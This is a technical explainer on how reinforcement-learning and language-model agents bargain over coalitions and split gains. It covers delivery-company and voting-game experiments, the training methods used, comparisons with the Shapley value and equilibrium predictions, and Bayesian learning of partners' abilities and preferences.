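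A proposer's baseline is the critic's estimate of what the company will earn from the current state, because there are infinitely many possible splits to compare. If company 1 expects 0.408 as proposer and its offer fails, it ends up with about 0.352, an advantage of −0.056. Overpaying by 0.01 reduces its earnings by only 0.01, so a proposer that is unsure of the thresholds does well to offer a little extra.

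The same advantage adjusts both the choice of partners and the split. If company 1 invites company 3 but offers too little, the refusal makes company 1 less likely to invite company 3 again or to repeat the low offer. Early in training, company 1 could therefore learn to avoid company 3 because its own offers were too low.

### Updating the network

Bachrach and colleagues' proposal game uses SARSA, a method that estimates the value of each action and then favours the actions with high values. It takes its name from the sequence of state, action, reward, next state and next action. After each step, it updates its estimate:

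Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + learning rate × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose company 2 values refusing at 0.30. It refuses, earns nothing that round, and in the next round accepts an offer that it values at 0.36. With a γ of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for refusing rises to 0.3042. SARSA(λ), the version Bachrach and colleagues used, also passes part of each correction back to earlier steps. With their λ of 0.1, the previous step gets about a tenth of the correction. A neural network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons stores the estimates because there are too many states for a table.

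Chen and colleagues added a recurrent network to SARSA(λ) so that their agents could use earlier rounds. Each agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise picks one at random. This rule can't reproduce the 85% invitation rate of the three-carrier equilibrium, because that equilibrium mixes two equally good actions.

An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, alongside a critic that evaluates it. Bachrach and colleagues used one for their grid world, with V-trace to correct for experience that came from a slightly older version of the policy.

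Mak and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes several updates from the same batch of negotiations but limits how far they can move the policy. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A its advantage. Training increases the average of:

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A] + βH

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Mak and colleagues set ε at 0.05. If company 3 accepts an offer with a probability of 50% and the advantage is negative, training on the batch stops lowering that probability once it reaches 47.5%. H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random it is, and β sets the reward for randomness.

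For splits, the limit depends on how certain the proposer already is. With parameters of 10000, 10000 and 1.001, moving the average by less than 0.02 percentage points is enough to reach the limit for an offer one standard deviation away. So a company that is very sure of its offers can change them only slowly.

### What the agents share

The counterfactual baseline requires a critic that sees every company's action. In Mak and colleagues' later design, the three companies have separate actors but train one critic together. Their earlier design used independent PPO, in which each company has its own actor and its own baseline. The systems compare as follows:

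| System | Learning method | Shared in training | Used when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachrach and colleagues, proposals | SARSA(λ) | No networks | The agent's own value network |
| Bachrach and colleagues, grid world | Actor-critic with V-trace | No networks | The agent's own actor |
| Chen and colleagues | SARSA(λ) with a recurrent network | No networks | The agent's own value network |
| Mak and colleagues, earlier design | Independent PPO | No networks | The company's own actor |
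| Mak and colleagues, later design | PPO with counterfactual baseline | One critic | The company's own actor |

The baseline in the earlier design estimated only the value of the starting state, or roughly how promising the map is. Earning 0.10 is good when the customers are far apart and poor when the routes overlap. But the baseline was the same for every move in the negotiation, so it could not separate skill from the luck of being chosen to propose.

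A shared critic helps with that problem, but it learns from every company's rewards, so the training operator must have those rewards even if the companies' preferences are private. If company 3's reward included its private cost of joining, company 3 would have to reveal that cost to the operator or train on a made-up one. After training, the companies can act without the critic.

### The accept-everything trap

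Mak and colleagues found that learners could quickly settle on a simple policy of always proposing the grand coalition and accepting every offer. This policy is fairly profitable. In the earlier design, which forced equal shares, each of the three carriers would earn 0.293 every time.

Companies 1 and 2 could do better as a pair, with 0.38 each, but they must first learn to recognise such opportunities on the map. Until then, a company that proposes a pair chooses its partner blindly. Company 1 would earn 0.38 with company 2 but only 0.12 with company 3, so a blind choice earns it 0.25 on average. Training therefore discourages pairs before the network has learned which ones are good.

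Refusing doesn't help either, because if everyone always proposes the grand coalition, a refusal only brings the same 0.293 one round later, worth 0.290 at the earlier design's γ of 0.99. The policy is still not an equilibrium, since company 1 could propose the pair with company 2 and company 2 would accept. But the learners soon stop trying such proposals. In a batch of 256 negotiations, company 1 makes the first proposal about 85 times. If it leaves out company 3 once in 1,000 proposals, it does so about once every 12 batches, which is too rarely to learn when doing so is to its advantage.

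Mak and colleagues countered this with a strong entropy bonus. They started β at 0.75 and lowered it steadily over 10,000 rounds of training, with a floor of 0.2. If the advantages of two actions differ by one standard deviation, the bonus makes it best to choose the better action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/β)), which is 79% at the start and 99% at the floor. The network therefore tries the worse action regularly while it is still learning to read the map.

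When two actions are nearly equal, the bonus often leads the company to choose the worse one. With a β of 0.2, this happens 27% of the time if the actions differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. Many decisions about including a third company are this close.

The trap is less stable when shares are negotiable. If company 2 accepts everything, company 1 soon learns to keep almost the whole gain, which gives company 2 a reason to start refusing. The later objective still includes an entropy term, but Mak and colleagues also gave these agents more help before and during training.

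### Practising late rounds

Mak and colleagues start negotiations in random rounds, which gives the companies much more practice at late rounds. If every negotiation started in round 1 and 95% of offers succeeded, only one in 160,000 would reach round 5. The network might then lose what it had learned about late rounds, because updates for early rounds also change the parameters it uses in later ones. With random starts, about 228 of the 2,048 negotiations in each batch begin in each round from 1 to 9.

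This is less necessary in Bachrach and colleagues' proposal game. After each refusal, the game continues with a fixed probability, so the situation is the same in every round and what an agent learns in round 1 also applies in round 5.

### How much the agents know about coalition values

Mak and colleagues pre-trained the network to predict coalition values. They picked one coalition at random on each of a million maps, calculated the best routes and trained the network on 80% of the results. The actors and critics then started from the layers that had learned to process the map. A company that can already recognise overlapping routes is less likely to get stuck accepting every offer, and it can better judge what a percentage of the gain is worth.

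Mak and colleagues' claim that their agents lack the characteristic function is true only of the map on which the agents are bargaining. In training, the million examples give them coalition values for other maps, and the reward for each deal is a fraction of another such value. With 10,000 batches of 2,048 negotiations, the rewards could reflect about 20 million more values. The trained network therefore contains an approximate characteristic function, which it applies to new maps.

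This also affects the claim that the method saves computation. A million coalition values would fill the complete tables for 250,000 three-company maps. Three companies that negotiated every day would take almost 700 years to see that many maps, so the training saves computation only if many groups use the same network. Calculating the values directly would take about three hours at the 0.047 seconds per table that Mak and colleagues report, which is practical for three companies but would not be for large fleets with complicated routes.

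The case for learning should be stronger with ten companies, where a single map has 1,013 coalition values. But the network would need training examples from those larger coalitions, and Mak and colleagues tested only three companies. The depots also never moved, so a company that opened one elsewhere might need a newly trained network.

Agents still don't know each other's preferences after pre-training, since routes contain no information about them. The question of what agents know about each other does not arise in *BRIDGE*, a 2026 method that treats the search for the best division into groups as a decision problem with one decision-maker, so no company can refuse its place.

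In *Cooperative Logistics*, Mak, Pearce and colleagues proposed replacing even the calculated rewards with a neural network's estimates. This could avoid millions of route calculations, but the agents would learn from the network's mistakes. If the network valued the pair of companies 2 and 3 at 0.50 instead of 0.01, both could learn to prefer a partnership that saves them almost nothing.

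## What trained agents agreed to in experiments

Researchers have judged trained negotiators by whether they earn more than simple bots, whether their shares match the Shapley value, and whether they behave as an equilibrium predicts. Agents can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the three-carrier example, companies that played the equilibrium perfectly would miss their Shapley values by about 0.05 on average and score only about 15% on Mak and colleagues' main measure of accuracy.

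### Five agents dividing a fixed prize

Bachrach and colleagues trained groups of five agents on their weighted voting game. The weights varied around 6, every agent could see them, and a team needed a total weight of 15 to win the prize. Each group played 500,000 training games on 150 sets of weights and then played on 50 new sets.

To measure bargaining skill, the researchers put a bot in one of the five seats. A weight-proportional bot picks a winning team at random and offers each member a share in proportion to its weight. A Shapley-proportional bot does the same with Shapley values. The researchers compared each bot's earnings with those of a trained agent in the same seat:

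| Player in the seat | Average share of the prize |
|---|---|
| Trained agent | 0.203 |
| Shapley-proportional bot | 0.185 |
| Weight-proportional bot | 0.178 |

The figure of 0.203 can't be a true average over five trained agents, because each game pays out either the whole prize or nothing, so five agents can average at most 0.2. An average that gave extra weight to the stronger seats could exceed 0.2, but Bachrach and colleagues describe a procedure that covers every seat, and they do not explain the excess. If the same error affects both 0.203 and the 0.178 it is compared with, the difference of 0.025 may still be about right. They call this difference a 10% advantage, although it is 14% of 0.178.

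A bot that takes a trained agent's seat averages less than 0.2, which is evidence that the trained agents are skilled negotiators. An average of 0.2 would not show this by itself, because five equally bad negotiators would also average 0.2 if they always reached agreement.

The bots were fairly easy to beat. When offered exactly the share they treat as fair, they accept only half the time, and an extra tenth of the prize raises that probability to just 62%. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that tuning this acceptance rule might improve the bots, and they claim only that their agents negotiate sensibly.

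It is also unclear whether the trained agents had a chance to adapt to the bots. Bachrach and colleagues write in one place that the agents met bots only after training, and in another that each mixed group trained together. In one test, agents that had trained with the weight-proportional bot faced the Shapley-proportional bot instead, which earned 0.188, compared with 0.185 before. Familiarity with a particular bot therefore seems to explain little of the agents' advantage.

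### Why the shares were more equal than the Shapley value

In a separate experiment, Bachrach and colleagues trained and tested agents on the same 20 sets of weights. In most cases, an agent's average earnings were close to its Shapley value. The same was true in the grid world, where agents form teams by walking to a coloured patch.

The agents' earnings matched their Shapley values even more closely when the weights varied less, but this is weak evidence. If any three of the five agents can win, they all have a Shapley value of 0.2, and agents that treat each other alike will earn about 0.2 each whatever they have learned. Games with unequal power are a better test, and the match was worse in those games. Strong agents earned more than weak ones, but by less than the Shapley value predicts.

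Bachrach and colleagues tested whether the agents had failed to work out who was strong. They trained a network smaller than the agents' own on the correct Shapley values, and it learned to predict them accurately. When they then gave the negotiating agents everyone's Shapley value in every state, the same pattern appeared. They concluded that the learning process was the cause. Either the agents had not found a strong policy for these bargaining rules, or learning alongside one another had led them to a different outcome.

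Another possibility is that the Shapley value is the wrong prediction for this game. Bachrach and colleagues work through an example with two large agents of weight 0.4 each and three small ones of weight 0.2 each, where a team needs a total weight of 1. They calculate that if the game is limited to ten rounds, the equilibrium shares are less equal than the Shapley value. But their trained agents played a game with no fixed last round, which had a fixed chance of continuing after each refusal.

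Without a last round, the equilibrium for this example is easy to find. Two small agents can take the place of one large agent in many teams. If a large agent costs more than twice as much as a small one, proposers will therefore replace it where they can. If it costs less, everyone will want to recruit it. The price settles at exactly twice that of a small agent, as long as the game continues after a refusal at least 60% of the time and the prize can be divided finely:

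| Prediction | Each large agent | Each small agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Equilibrium without a fixed last round | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Shapley value | 0.300 | 0.133 |
| Equilibrium with ten rounds | 0.315 | 0.124 |

If the chance of continuing is below 60%, the equilibrium is even more equal. So in this example, self-interested agents that bargain well should deviate from the Shapley value in the direction that Bachrach and colleagues observed. This may not explain all of their results, because each set of weights has its own equilibrium and the agents had to divide the prize into whole units.

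The ten-round figures are a poor guide because they depend heavily on the deadline. With a finely divisible prize, backward induction gives each large agent 0.204 with eight rounds remaining and 0.341 with ten.

In the grid world, an agent's power also depended on things the characteristic function leaves out, such as where it started. Bachrach and colleagues moved the highest-weight agent's starting position from the edge of a patch to ten squares away. Its Shapley value stayed the same, but its share of the prize fell considerably as the distance grew, because the others had time to form a team before it arrived.

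### Which partners the delivery companies chose

The delivery companies had a harder task in one respect, because they had to judge from the map how much each coalition would gain. In their earlier study, which imposed equal shares, Mak and colleagues measured how often a company proposed the correct coalition, the one that would earn it the most. In the three-carrier example, the correct proposal for companies 1 and 2 is to pair with each other, which earns each 0.38. Company 3's proposals do not count on this map, because the other two should refuse any coalition that includes it.

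The later study repeated the test with negotiable shares:

| Policy | Correct coalition | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, equal shares imposed | 79% | 4.2% |
| Trained, shares negotiated | 77% | 3.9% |
| The same, with up to 30 rounds | 76% | 4.1% |
| The same, with γ = 1 | 68% | 6.1% |
| Bot that always proposes the grand coalition | 62% | 8% |
| Random bot | 25% | 32% |

The gap is supposed to show how much value a company loses by proposing the wrong coalition. As printed, the formula compares the total gains of the two coalitions:

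gap = [v(correct coalition) − v(proposed coalition)] / v(correct coalition)

This can't be the formula behind the results, because no coalition has a larger total gain than the grand coalition, so a bot that always proposes the grand coalition could never have a positive gap. Gains per member give more plausible numbers. When company 1 proposes all three companies instead of the pair, it loses (0.38 − 0.293)/0.38, or 23%. The bot's average of 8% implies a similar loss of about 21% each time it is wrong.

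On this reading, training removes about two fifths of the bot's mistakes and half of its losses. In the earlier study, companies 1 and 2 were right about 80% of the time and company 3 about 78%. The depots are equally far apart, so their positions do not explain the difference, which may be due to chance in the five training runs.

The score is harder to interpret when shares are negotiable, because the best coalition then depends on how its members would divide the gain. Mak and colleagues again define the correct coalition as the one that maximises the proposer's reward, and their worked example compares equal shares. By that standard, company 1 makes a mistake when it proposes all three companies, keeps 0.408 and gives the others just enough to accept, even though it would get only 0.38 from an equal split with company 2. In the equilibrium at γ = 0.95, companies 1 and 2 propose all three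 about 85% of the time, so they would score only about 15%.

The result for a γ of 1 is ambiguous for a similar reason. Mak and colleagues suspect that removing the discount made the rewards noisier and learning harder, but removing it also changes the game. In the three-carrier example, the grand coalition becomes almost certain as γ approaches 1, and the measure counts that as an error. However, the trained companies still proposed roughly equal shares, so they probably had not moved to this equilibrium.

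### From greedy offers to equal ones

Mak and colleagues ran the later experiment ten times, with 10,000 batches of negotiations in each run. They divide the learning into three phases:

1. **Greedy offers.** For about the first 300 batches, proposers ask for most of the gain, up to 90%. Responders sometimes accept, but they gradually learn to refuse, and negotiations take longer.
2. **Pressure from refusals.** Agreement becomes quick, but the shares remain unequal. Responders then learn that they can earn more by refusing and perhaps making the next offer, and proposers have to offer more.
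3. **Equal offers.** Proposers offer roughly equal shares, and nearly all negotiations end in the first round.

While responders still answer more or less at random, proposers gain by demanding more, because a higher demand is no more likely to fail. The first phase lasts about 600,000 negotiations, far more than real companies could hold.

By the end of training, agents took an average of 1.03 rounds to agree, close to the single round that Okada's theory predicts. Speed alone is weak evidence of good bargaining, because three bots that accept everything also agree in one round, and Mak and colleagues calculate that three random bots need only 1.775 rounds.

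### Does equal sharing show rational play?

Mak and colleagues think Okada's theory predicts equal sharing in their game, so they see the third phase as evidence that the companies learned to bargain rationally. However, the three-carrier example from the same study fails Okada's condition for equal sharing among patient companies, because companies 1 and 2 gain more per member as a pair than all three do together. Judging by the bot's score, such maps seem to be common, since the grand coalition was the wrong choice in 38% of the scored cases.

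For the three carriers, the candidate outcomes are quite different:

| Outcome | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Average distance from the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all three | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.141 |
| Equal shares for companies 1 and 2 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0 | 0.066 |
| Equilibrium at γ = 0.95, expected | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.126 | 0.053 |
| Shapley value | 0.457 | 0.342 | 0.082 | 0 |

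The companies also cannot have learned another stationary equilibrium in which all three share equally. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* proves that expected payoffs are unique in three-player games where any two players can form a coalition, provided that no equilibrium involves delay. The three-carrier game meets both conditions, so 0.371, 0.371 and 0.126 are its only stationary equilibrium payoffs.

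On the other maps, near-equal sharing fits the theory. If the grand coalition has the highest gain per member and γ is 0.95, the proposer should keep 36.7% and give each of the others 31.7%. The theory also predicts a nearly equal split when companies 1 and 2 form a pair, with 54% for the proposer and 46% for its partner. The theory differs most from a norm of equal sharing when a weak third company joins. In equilibrium, company 1 would offer company 3 only 13.6% of the gain, whereas the norm would either give company 3 a third or leave it out.

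The published average cannot show which of these the companies learned. Mak and colleagues plot the share that company 1 proposes for itself, averaged over many maps, and find that it approaches an equal share. But the customers' locations are random, so company 1 is in a strong position on some maps and a weak one on others.

Suppose company 1 took each of the three positions in the example equally often. When it proposed a three-company deal, it would keep 46% of the gain in either strong position and 20% in the weak one. Its average would be about 38%, not far from a third, even though no individual split was equal. A better test would measure the weak company's share, using only maps with one weak company.

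The comparison with the Shapley value has a similar weakness. Mak and colleagues report an R² of 0.76, so the Shapley values account for about three quarters of the variation in what the companies earned. Some of this match comes from the maps, because when routes overlap a lot, every company tends to have a high Shapley value and would also earn a lot from an equal split. The earnings from a bot that always split equally would therefore also correlate positively with the Shapley values, and its R² would be a useful baseline.

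The companies learned more than equal sharing. When the others left company 1 out, it usually had a low Shapley value. Leaving out a company that contributes little and dividing the gain equally among the rest can come fairly close to the Shapley value, as the second row of the table shows. This rule would explain much of what Mak and colleagues observed, including the correlation and the near-equal offers.

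Mak and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 0.08 and a mean absolute error of 0.01, but they almost certainly swapped the two. If both figures were right, at least one company's earnings would differ from its Shapley value by 8 or more, which is nine times the entire gain in the three-carrier example. With the labels exchanged, the mean absolute error is 0.08, about as large as company 3's whole Shapley value. Weak companies could therefore have large relative errors even when the overall fit is good.

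### What a message channel changed

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents would bargain differently if they could send messages. Three agents played a weighted voting game for up to 20 rounds with γ = 0.98. The three-symbol messages had no fixed meaning and did not bind the sender.

In one experiment, two of their agents negotiated with a third based on the design of Bachrach and colleagues, which could also use the channel. The researchers then switched the channel off:

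| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deals that left someone out | 89.5% | 65.75% |
| Average earnings of Chen and colleagues' agents | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| Average earnings of the third agent | 26.8 | 24.4 |

Together, the three agents earned about 11% more when they could send messages. Every winning team receives the same prize, so messages could raise the total only by helping agents agree sooner or more often. Chen and colleagues found that agents with messages agreed in fewer rounds. They suggest that small coalitions form faster because fewer members have to consent.

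The extra earnings did not go equally to everyone. When two trained agents faced one bot that could send only a fixed message, the channel made the trained agents more likely to form a team and leave the bot out. The pair also had a broader advantage in these experiments, where two agents of the same type faced one of another. They may have benefited from understanding each other as well as from bargaining better.

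The prize in a voting game is fixed, so leaving someone out doesn't reduce it. If messages had the same effect on the delivery companies, companies 1 and 2 would form their pair more often, and the 0.12 that company 3 adds would be lost. But messages might also help all three agree, and an experiment with a fixed prize cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### Why people also move towards equal splits

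People make more equal offers when bargaining is harder to think through. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025), groups of three divided a prize by majority vote in games of one, two or three rounds. In theory, a proposer should offer as little as possible to the partner with the weakest prospects.

That partner can be hard to identify. Suppose Alice makes the first offer, Bob the second and Carol the third, and everyone knows this order. Making the last offer puts Carol in a strong position, so Bob would have to offer her a large share to win her support in the second round. He would therefore leave her out. Carol can expect nothing if Alice's offer fails, so in theory she lets Alice keep the entire prize.

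Students at the California Institute of Technology exploited weak partners in short games but much less in long ones:

| Rounds in the game | Proposer's average share | Equal splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 9% |
| 2 | 69% | 7% |
| 3 | Just over 50% | 62% |

These figures cover offers to a single weak partner. Students at the University of California, Irvine, who had lower average mathematics scores, moved towards equal offers sooner. In some three-round games, 90% of such offers were equal. A general preference for fairness would not explain this change, because the same kinds of students made very unequal offers in simple games.

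Agranov and colleagues explain it partly by the proposer's uncertainty. Let the prize be 1, and suppose the proposer thinks its partner's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some limit L of at least ½. An offer of x then succeeds with probability x/L. If the proposer expects d after a refusal, its average payoff is:

(x/L)(1 − x) + (1 − x/L)d

This is highest when x = (1 − d)/2, so a proposer that expects nothing after a refusal should offer half, and one that expects 0.2 should offer 0.4.

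A proposer that expects to do well in another round can risk a refusal, so uncertainty alone does not make offers equal. In the three-carrier equilibrium, another round is worth 0.352 to company 1, or 46% of what it can gain with company 2. If company 1 knew this but knew nothing about the minimum company 2 would accept, then under the formula it would offer 27% and keep 73%. This split looks more like those in the first phase of training than those in the last.

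People and the trained companies were more alike in how responders behaved. As the games grew longer, people became more likely to vote against unequal proposals. Given how they voted, an equal split with one weak partner was close to the most profitable offer. The trained companies' proposers also moved towards equality after responders began refusing low offers. Those responders were not rewarded for fairness, so self-interest alone can produce the same pattern.

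### Language models as negotiators

More recent experiments use language models, which can negotiate without training on the particular game. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a single model play three representatives, each told to do the best for its own group. One representative made the only offer, and all three voted on it. All three could see the payoffs, so hidden preferences could not explain a failure to agree.

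In games with conflicting interests using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and each left one group worse off than no deal. Only two offers passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone.

Ali then tested unanimity in 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba. In each game, one representative asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. The proposer usually offered something else. In one game, the groups would have received 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal, and the second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered 77, 33 and 71, and the second representative voted no.

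Only 6 of the 60 games ended in a deal that helped everyone. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31 of 60. That is about what choosing at random would achieve, because two of the four available plans helped everyone. The voters did much better. Across both versions of the experiment, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative whose group stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83.

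These proposers asked for too much from partners who could refuse, as the delivery companies did in their first phase of training. The companies eventually learned from those refusals, but Ali's proposers couldn't because they made only one final offer per game. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may negotiate better.

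## Inferring partners' abilities and preferences from their behaviour

Companies that negotiate every week can learn about one another from the results of their joint work and from their offers and answers. Results mostly show abilities. A company with unreliable drivers can't make parcels arrive on time by pretending to be better than it is. Offers and answers show preferences but are easier to fake, since a company can refuse an offer it would have been glad to accept.

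### Learning abilities from results

In *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty*, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2010) developed a form of Bayesian reinforcement learning for agents that work together repeatedly. In each stage, the agents form coalitions, and the members of each coalition agree on a project and on the fraction of the reward each will receive, then carry out the project. The result depends partly on luck and partly on the members' abilities, called their types. Each agent knows its own type, assigns probabilities to the others' types and sees only the results of its own coalition.

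In their example, a skilled carpenter chooses between two electricians, here called A and B. A successful ambitious project earns 1,000, a successful moderate one earns 500, and a failure earns nothing.

| Electrician's type | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds | Carpenter's belief about A | Carpenter's belief about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Medium | 40% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
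| Bad | 10% | 70% | 30% | 20% |

An ambitious project with electrician B has an expected reward of 540, compared with 415 for a moderate one. With electrician A, the expected reward is 430 for an ambitious project and 400 for a moderate one. If both electricians would accept the same fraction of the reward, the carpenter should try the ambitious project with B.

Suppose that it fails. The carpenter then applies Bayes' rule:

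new belief in a type = z × P(result | project, type) × old belief in that type

where z makes the new beliefs add up to 1. For the three types, the products before this adjustment are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The new beliefs about B are therefore 22% good, 39% medium and 39% bad. The expected reward of another ambitious project with B falls to 370, and that of a moderate one to 391. The carpenter has learned nothing about A, whose ambitious project is still worth 430, so one failure is enough to make A the better choice.

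With several partners, an agent applies the same rule to combinations of types, because it cannot tell from a failure which partner was responsible. It must also know how each combination affects the chance of success, which Chalkiadakis and Boutilier assume it does.

### Weighing what a coalition teaches against what it pays

Choosing the highest expected reward each time can leave an agent with a mediocre partner forever. A stranger might be much better, but the agent will never find out unless it gives up some reward to try. The full solution therefore values an agreement for both its reward and the beliefs it leads to:

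Q(agreement, beliefs) = sum over types and results of P(types) × P(result | project, types) × [r × R(result) + γV(new beliefs)]

V(beliefs) = sum over agreements of P(agreement | beliefs) × Q(agreement, beliefs)

Here r is the agent's fraction, R(result) is the coalition's reward and V is the value of entering the next stage with given beliefs. V is an average because the carpenter can't form a coalition alone and has to predict which agreements the others will accept. In most reinforcement learning, V would be the value of the best available action.

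Computing this exactly is impractical. The number of type combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. The probability of each agreement also depends on the other agents' beliefs, which an agent can't track because it doesn't see the results of their projects. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier compare several approximations:

- **Myopic** agents consider only the immediate expected reward.
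- **MAP** (maximum a posteriori) agents treat each partner's most likely type as certain. Before the failure, a MAP carpenter would expect 800 from an ambitious project with B.
- **One-step lookahead** agents add the expected reward of the next stage, using a rough guess about which agreements will follow.
- **VPI** (value of perfect information) agents add a bonus for what they might learn, as if one project would reveal their partners' types exactly.

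The VPI bonus is the expected improvement in the agent's next choice. Suppose the carpenter knows that A is medium, so that either project with A is worth 400. After the failure, an ambitious project with B is worth only 370, and a myopic carpenter would choose A. But B has a 21.7% chance of being good, which would make the project worth 800, or 400 more than working with A. The bonus is 0.217 × 400 = 87, which raises the value of trying B again to 457. If B turns out not to be good, the carpenter can go back to A.

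This calculation overstates how much the carpenter would learn from one project, because even a good electrician fails at ambitious projects a fifth of the time. It also counts the benefit of discovering a good partner for only one stage, when the carpenter could benefit for many.

### What the learners earned

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested these methods on simulated designers, programmers and engineers who form companies to bid for software projects. Everyone knows the others' roles but not how good they are. Each run lasted 500 stages, with a discount factor of 0.985. The agents started either with uniform beliefs or with misleading ones, which gave a 70% probability to each partner's being something other than its true type. The table shows average rewards over the last 50 stages as a percentage of what fully informed agents earned, when the agents could negotiate for 50 rounds in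 each stage:

| Method | Five agents, uniform beliefs | Five agents, misleading beliefs | Ten agents, uniform beliefs | Ten agents, misleading beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 50% | 46% | 77% | 74% |
| MAP | 92% | 41% | 70% | 55% |
| Myopic | 28% | 35% | 62% | 58% |
| One-step lookahead | 29% | 27% | 40% | 43% |

VPI's advantage is that it depends little on the starting beliefs. MAP did far better with five agents and uniform beliefs, but it lost more than half of its earnings when the beliefs were misleading. Myopic agents had trouble building large companies because they had no immediate reason to form the pairs from which these could grow. A pair earned its members no more than they could earn alone. One-step lookahead did badly even though it considers the future, which Chalkiadakis and Boutilier attribute to its strong assumptions. For the first 50 stages, each agent assumes that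 the others still have their original beliefs, and after that it assumes that they share its own.

Long negotiations helped agents earn more while they were learning but could also stop them from exploring. With five agents and uniform beliefs, VPI agents that could make only one proposal per stage eventually earned 1,611 per stage, slightly more than the 1,503 earned by those with 50 rounds of negotiation. The agents with more rounds tended to settle into a stable arrangement early and then had little reason to try other partners.

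Agents could perform well without accurate beliefs about everyone. With ten agents and misleading starting beliefs, VPI agents finished by assigning a probability of at most 50% to a partner's true type in 82 of 90 cases. In *Sequential Decision Making in Repeated Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (2008), Chalkiadakis and Boutilier had explained that this is sensible because learning more about an unpromising partner may not be worthwhile.

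Agents can also use what they learn about their partners when the task changes. In another experiment, five bandits spent 400 stages on petty crimes before getting 100 chances to rob a train. The robbery had an 85% chance of a large payoff, but only if the right three bandits worked together. VPI agents earned the most in both phases, even when they didn't know which task was coming next. A delivery company could likewise use what it has learned about a partner's drivers when next week's customers are in a different part of the city.

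### Stability when beliefs differ

The core assumes that everyone agrees on what each coalition can gain. Agents with different beliefs may disagree, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier use the Bayesian core, which judges stability by what the agents expect. It has a weak and a strong version:

- An agreement is in the **weak Bayesian core** if no group can find a project and a split that would make every member strictly better off according to that member's own beliefs.
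- An agreement is in the **strong Bayesian core** if no agent believes that it could be strictly better off in another coalition whose other members would be at least as well off as they are now. Only the beliefs of the agent considering the move matter.

Suppose companies 1 and 2 each receive 0.38 from their current agreement but are unsure how reliable the other's drivers are. Company 1 thinks they would earn a total of 0.90 as a pair, while company 2 thinks they would earn 0.65. Company 1 believes that an equal split would give each of them 0.45, so the current agreement is not in the strong Bayesian core. To leave the agreement, company 1 would need at least 42.2% of the pair's earnings and company 2 at least 58.5%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no split would persuade both companies to leave, and this pair does not rule the current agreement out of the weak Bayesian core.

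*Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier, 2007) connects the Bayesian core to bargaining equilibrium. If the Bayesian core of the game and each of its subgames is nonempty, some equilibrium of the bargaining game produces an outcome in the game's Bayesian core. Conversely, a bargaining equilibrium with certain properties leads to an outcome in the Bayesian core.

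These theorems do not guarantee that learners will reach such an outcome. In the five-agent experiments with long negotiations, MAP agents with uniform beliefs settled in the Bayesian core in 27 of 30 runs, but VPI agents did so in none. The VPI agents often reached it but did not stay. They may have had good reason to leave, because an agreement can be stable simply because nobody has discovered a better partner.

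Finding the equilibria is also difficult. In *Coalitional Bargaining with Agent Type Uncertainty* (2007), Chalkiadakis and Boutilier express them as solutions to a polynomial optimisation problem and use a heuristic to approximate them. Checking stability is easier in some special cases. *Simple Coalitional Games with Beliefs* gives a fast algorithm for deciding whether the core is empty in games where a coalition either wins or loses, but the problem becomes harder when the agents can divide into several coalitions.

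Stability can also depend on when one checks it. In *Bayesian Coalitional Games*, Ieong and Shoham define separate cores for three stages: before agents receive private information, after each has received its own, and after all uncertainty has gone. A contract that satisfies everyone at one stage may therefore give someone a reason to leave at a later one.

### Learning a private minimum from refusals

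Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's agents update their beliefs after projects but not during negotiations. Project results provide evidence that is "not manipulable by the strategic choices of other agents", partly because coalition members in the model must carry out the agreed project. A real company could do bad work on purpose, but this would cost it money and make it a less attractive partner. Companies usually prefer to look more capable than they are, which is hard to do through results.

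With preferences, companies have the opposite incentive. A company gets better offers if the others think it is hard to satisfy, and it can create that impression by rejecting proposals.

In the private-minimum variant of the three-carrier example, company 3 needs a share of at least 0.02 or 0.08 to join, with equal probability. Suppose it refuses 0.05. Trained policies usually give some probability to every answer, so let company 3 refuse 90% of the time if its minimum is high and 10% of the time if it is low. Company 1's belief that the minimum is high then rises from 0.5 to:

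(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If company 3 bluffs when its minimum is low and refuses half the time, the belief rises only to:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

Without bluffing, a refusal multiplies the odds that company 3 has a high minimum by 0.9/0.1 = 9. With bluffing, the factor is only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so company 1 would need four refusals to become as sure as one refusal would make it without bluffing. If company 3 refused equally often with either minimum, company 1 would learn nothing from its refusals.

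The carpenter uses the same rule, but how often a bad electrician fails depends on the difficulty of the work, while how often company 3 refuses depends on its policy, which it can change. If company 1 still assumes that a company with a low minimum refuses 10% of the time when the true rate is now 50%, it will be 90% sure of a conclusion that has only a 64% chance of being true.

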